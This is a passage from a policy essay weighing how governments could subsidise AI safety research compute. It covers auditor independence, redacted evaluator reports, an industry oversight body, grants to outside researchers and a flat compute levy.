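Several critics doubt that evaluators who work inside a company can stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a company badge and a desk become friends with the people they should criticise. He also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. That seems right for judging a training run's purpose, since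 a reviewer can learn more by asking three engineers why they started the run than by reading its logs, especially if their answers differ.

Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards also worried about Anthropic's right to redact the evaluators' reports. Amodei has said the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This problem is easier to solve for a compute tier because the auditor would report to a tax agency that already keeps companies' secrets. The public could see the total discount and the error rate without seeing any research plans.

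The industry might also offer to check itself. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes reported plans for a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Competitors would have a reason to police one another if they shared a fixed subsidy budget, because one developer's exaggerated claims would leave less for the rest. If the subsidy were unlimited, they would all gain from a generous definition of safety research. Developers would also be reluctant to show unpublished plans to a body their rivals help run.

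The most sensible division of work is probably for cloud companies to supply the totals, specialists to judge the sampled projects, and a tax agency to hire the specialists and make the decision. The agency can legally demand records but lacks the specialists' knowledge. Specialists may be hard to find. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and most people who could do that can earn more by joining a development team.

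### Simpler options

A government that found all this too elaborate could shrink the price gap. In the earlier example of displacement, a 40% discount cost the government $233 million and produced $82 million of new research. If new research shrinks in proportion to the discount, a 10% discount would produce about $20 million of it for $52 million. That is slightly less per dollar of new research, even before counting the gaming, which would probably shrink faster than the research. But the government would get only a quarter as much new research, and reviewing a project would cost as much as before.

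The funder could also give the money to independent researchers. The 40% discount costs $200 million when the developer reports accurately, which would buy 100 million chip-hours at $2 each. That is more than twice what the American research pilot can supply in a year. The funder could pay the cloud company directly, and the grants would replace little of the researchers' own spending because few of them could afford the compute themselves. A developer might still try to route its work through a friendly laboratory, so the funder would need to see sponsorship contracts.

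Grants do require someone to judge the subject of each project, but a panel can do this by comparing proposals before spending anything, and the applicants have no product business to hide. The main drawback is that outsiders can't easily study a model its developer hasn't released, and some of the most important safety problems may appear first in unreleased models.

Charging one rate for all compute would remove the reason to relabel it. If the rate included a 2% levy, the developer with the $10 billion bill would pay $200 million in levy, enough to fund those grants. The developer would still have a reason to hide compute or move it abroad, but officials would only have to measure the compute, not judge its purpose. A flat rate would not by itself make developers favour safety over performance.

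A flat levy that pays for grants looks better than a research-subject tier for research that outsiders can do, because it funds the same kind of work with far less checking. The tier has a stronger case for experiments on unreleased models. Even there, the government could instead pay the developer for one named project at a time, although each contract would still need metering, expert review and a repayment rule.
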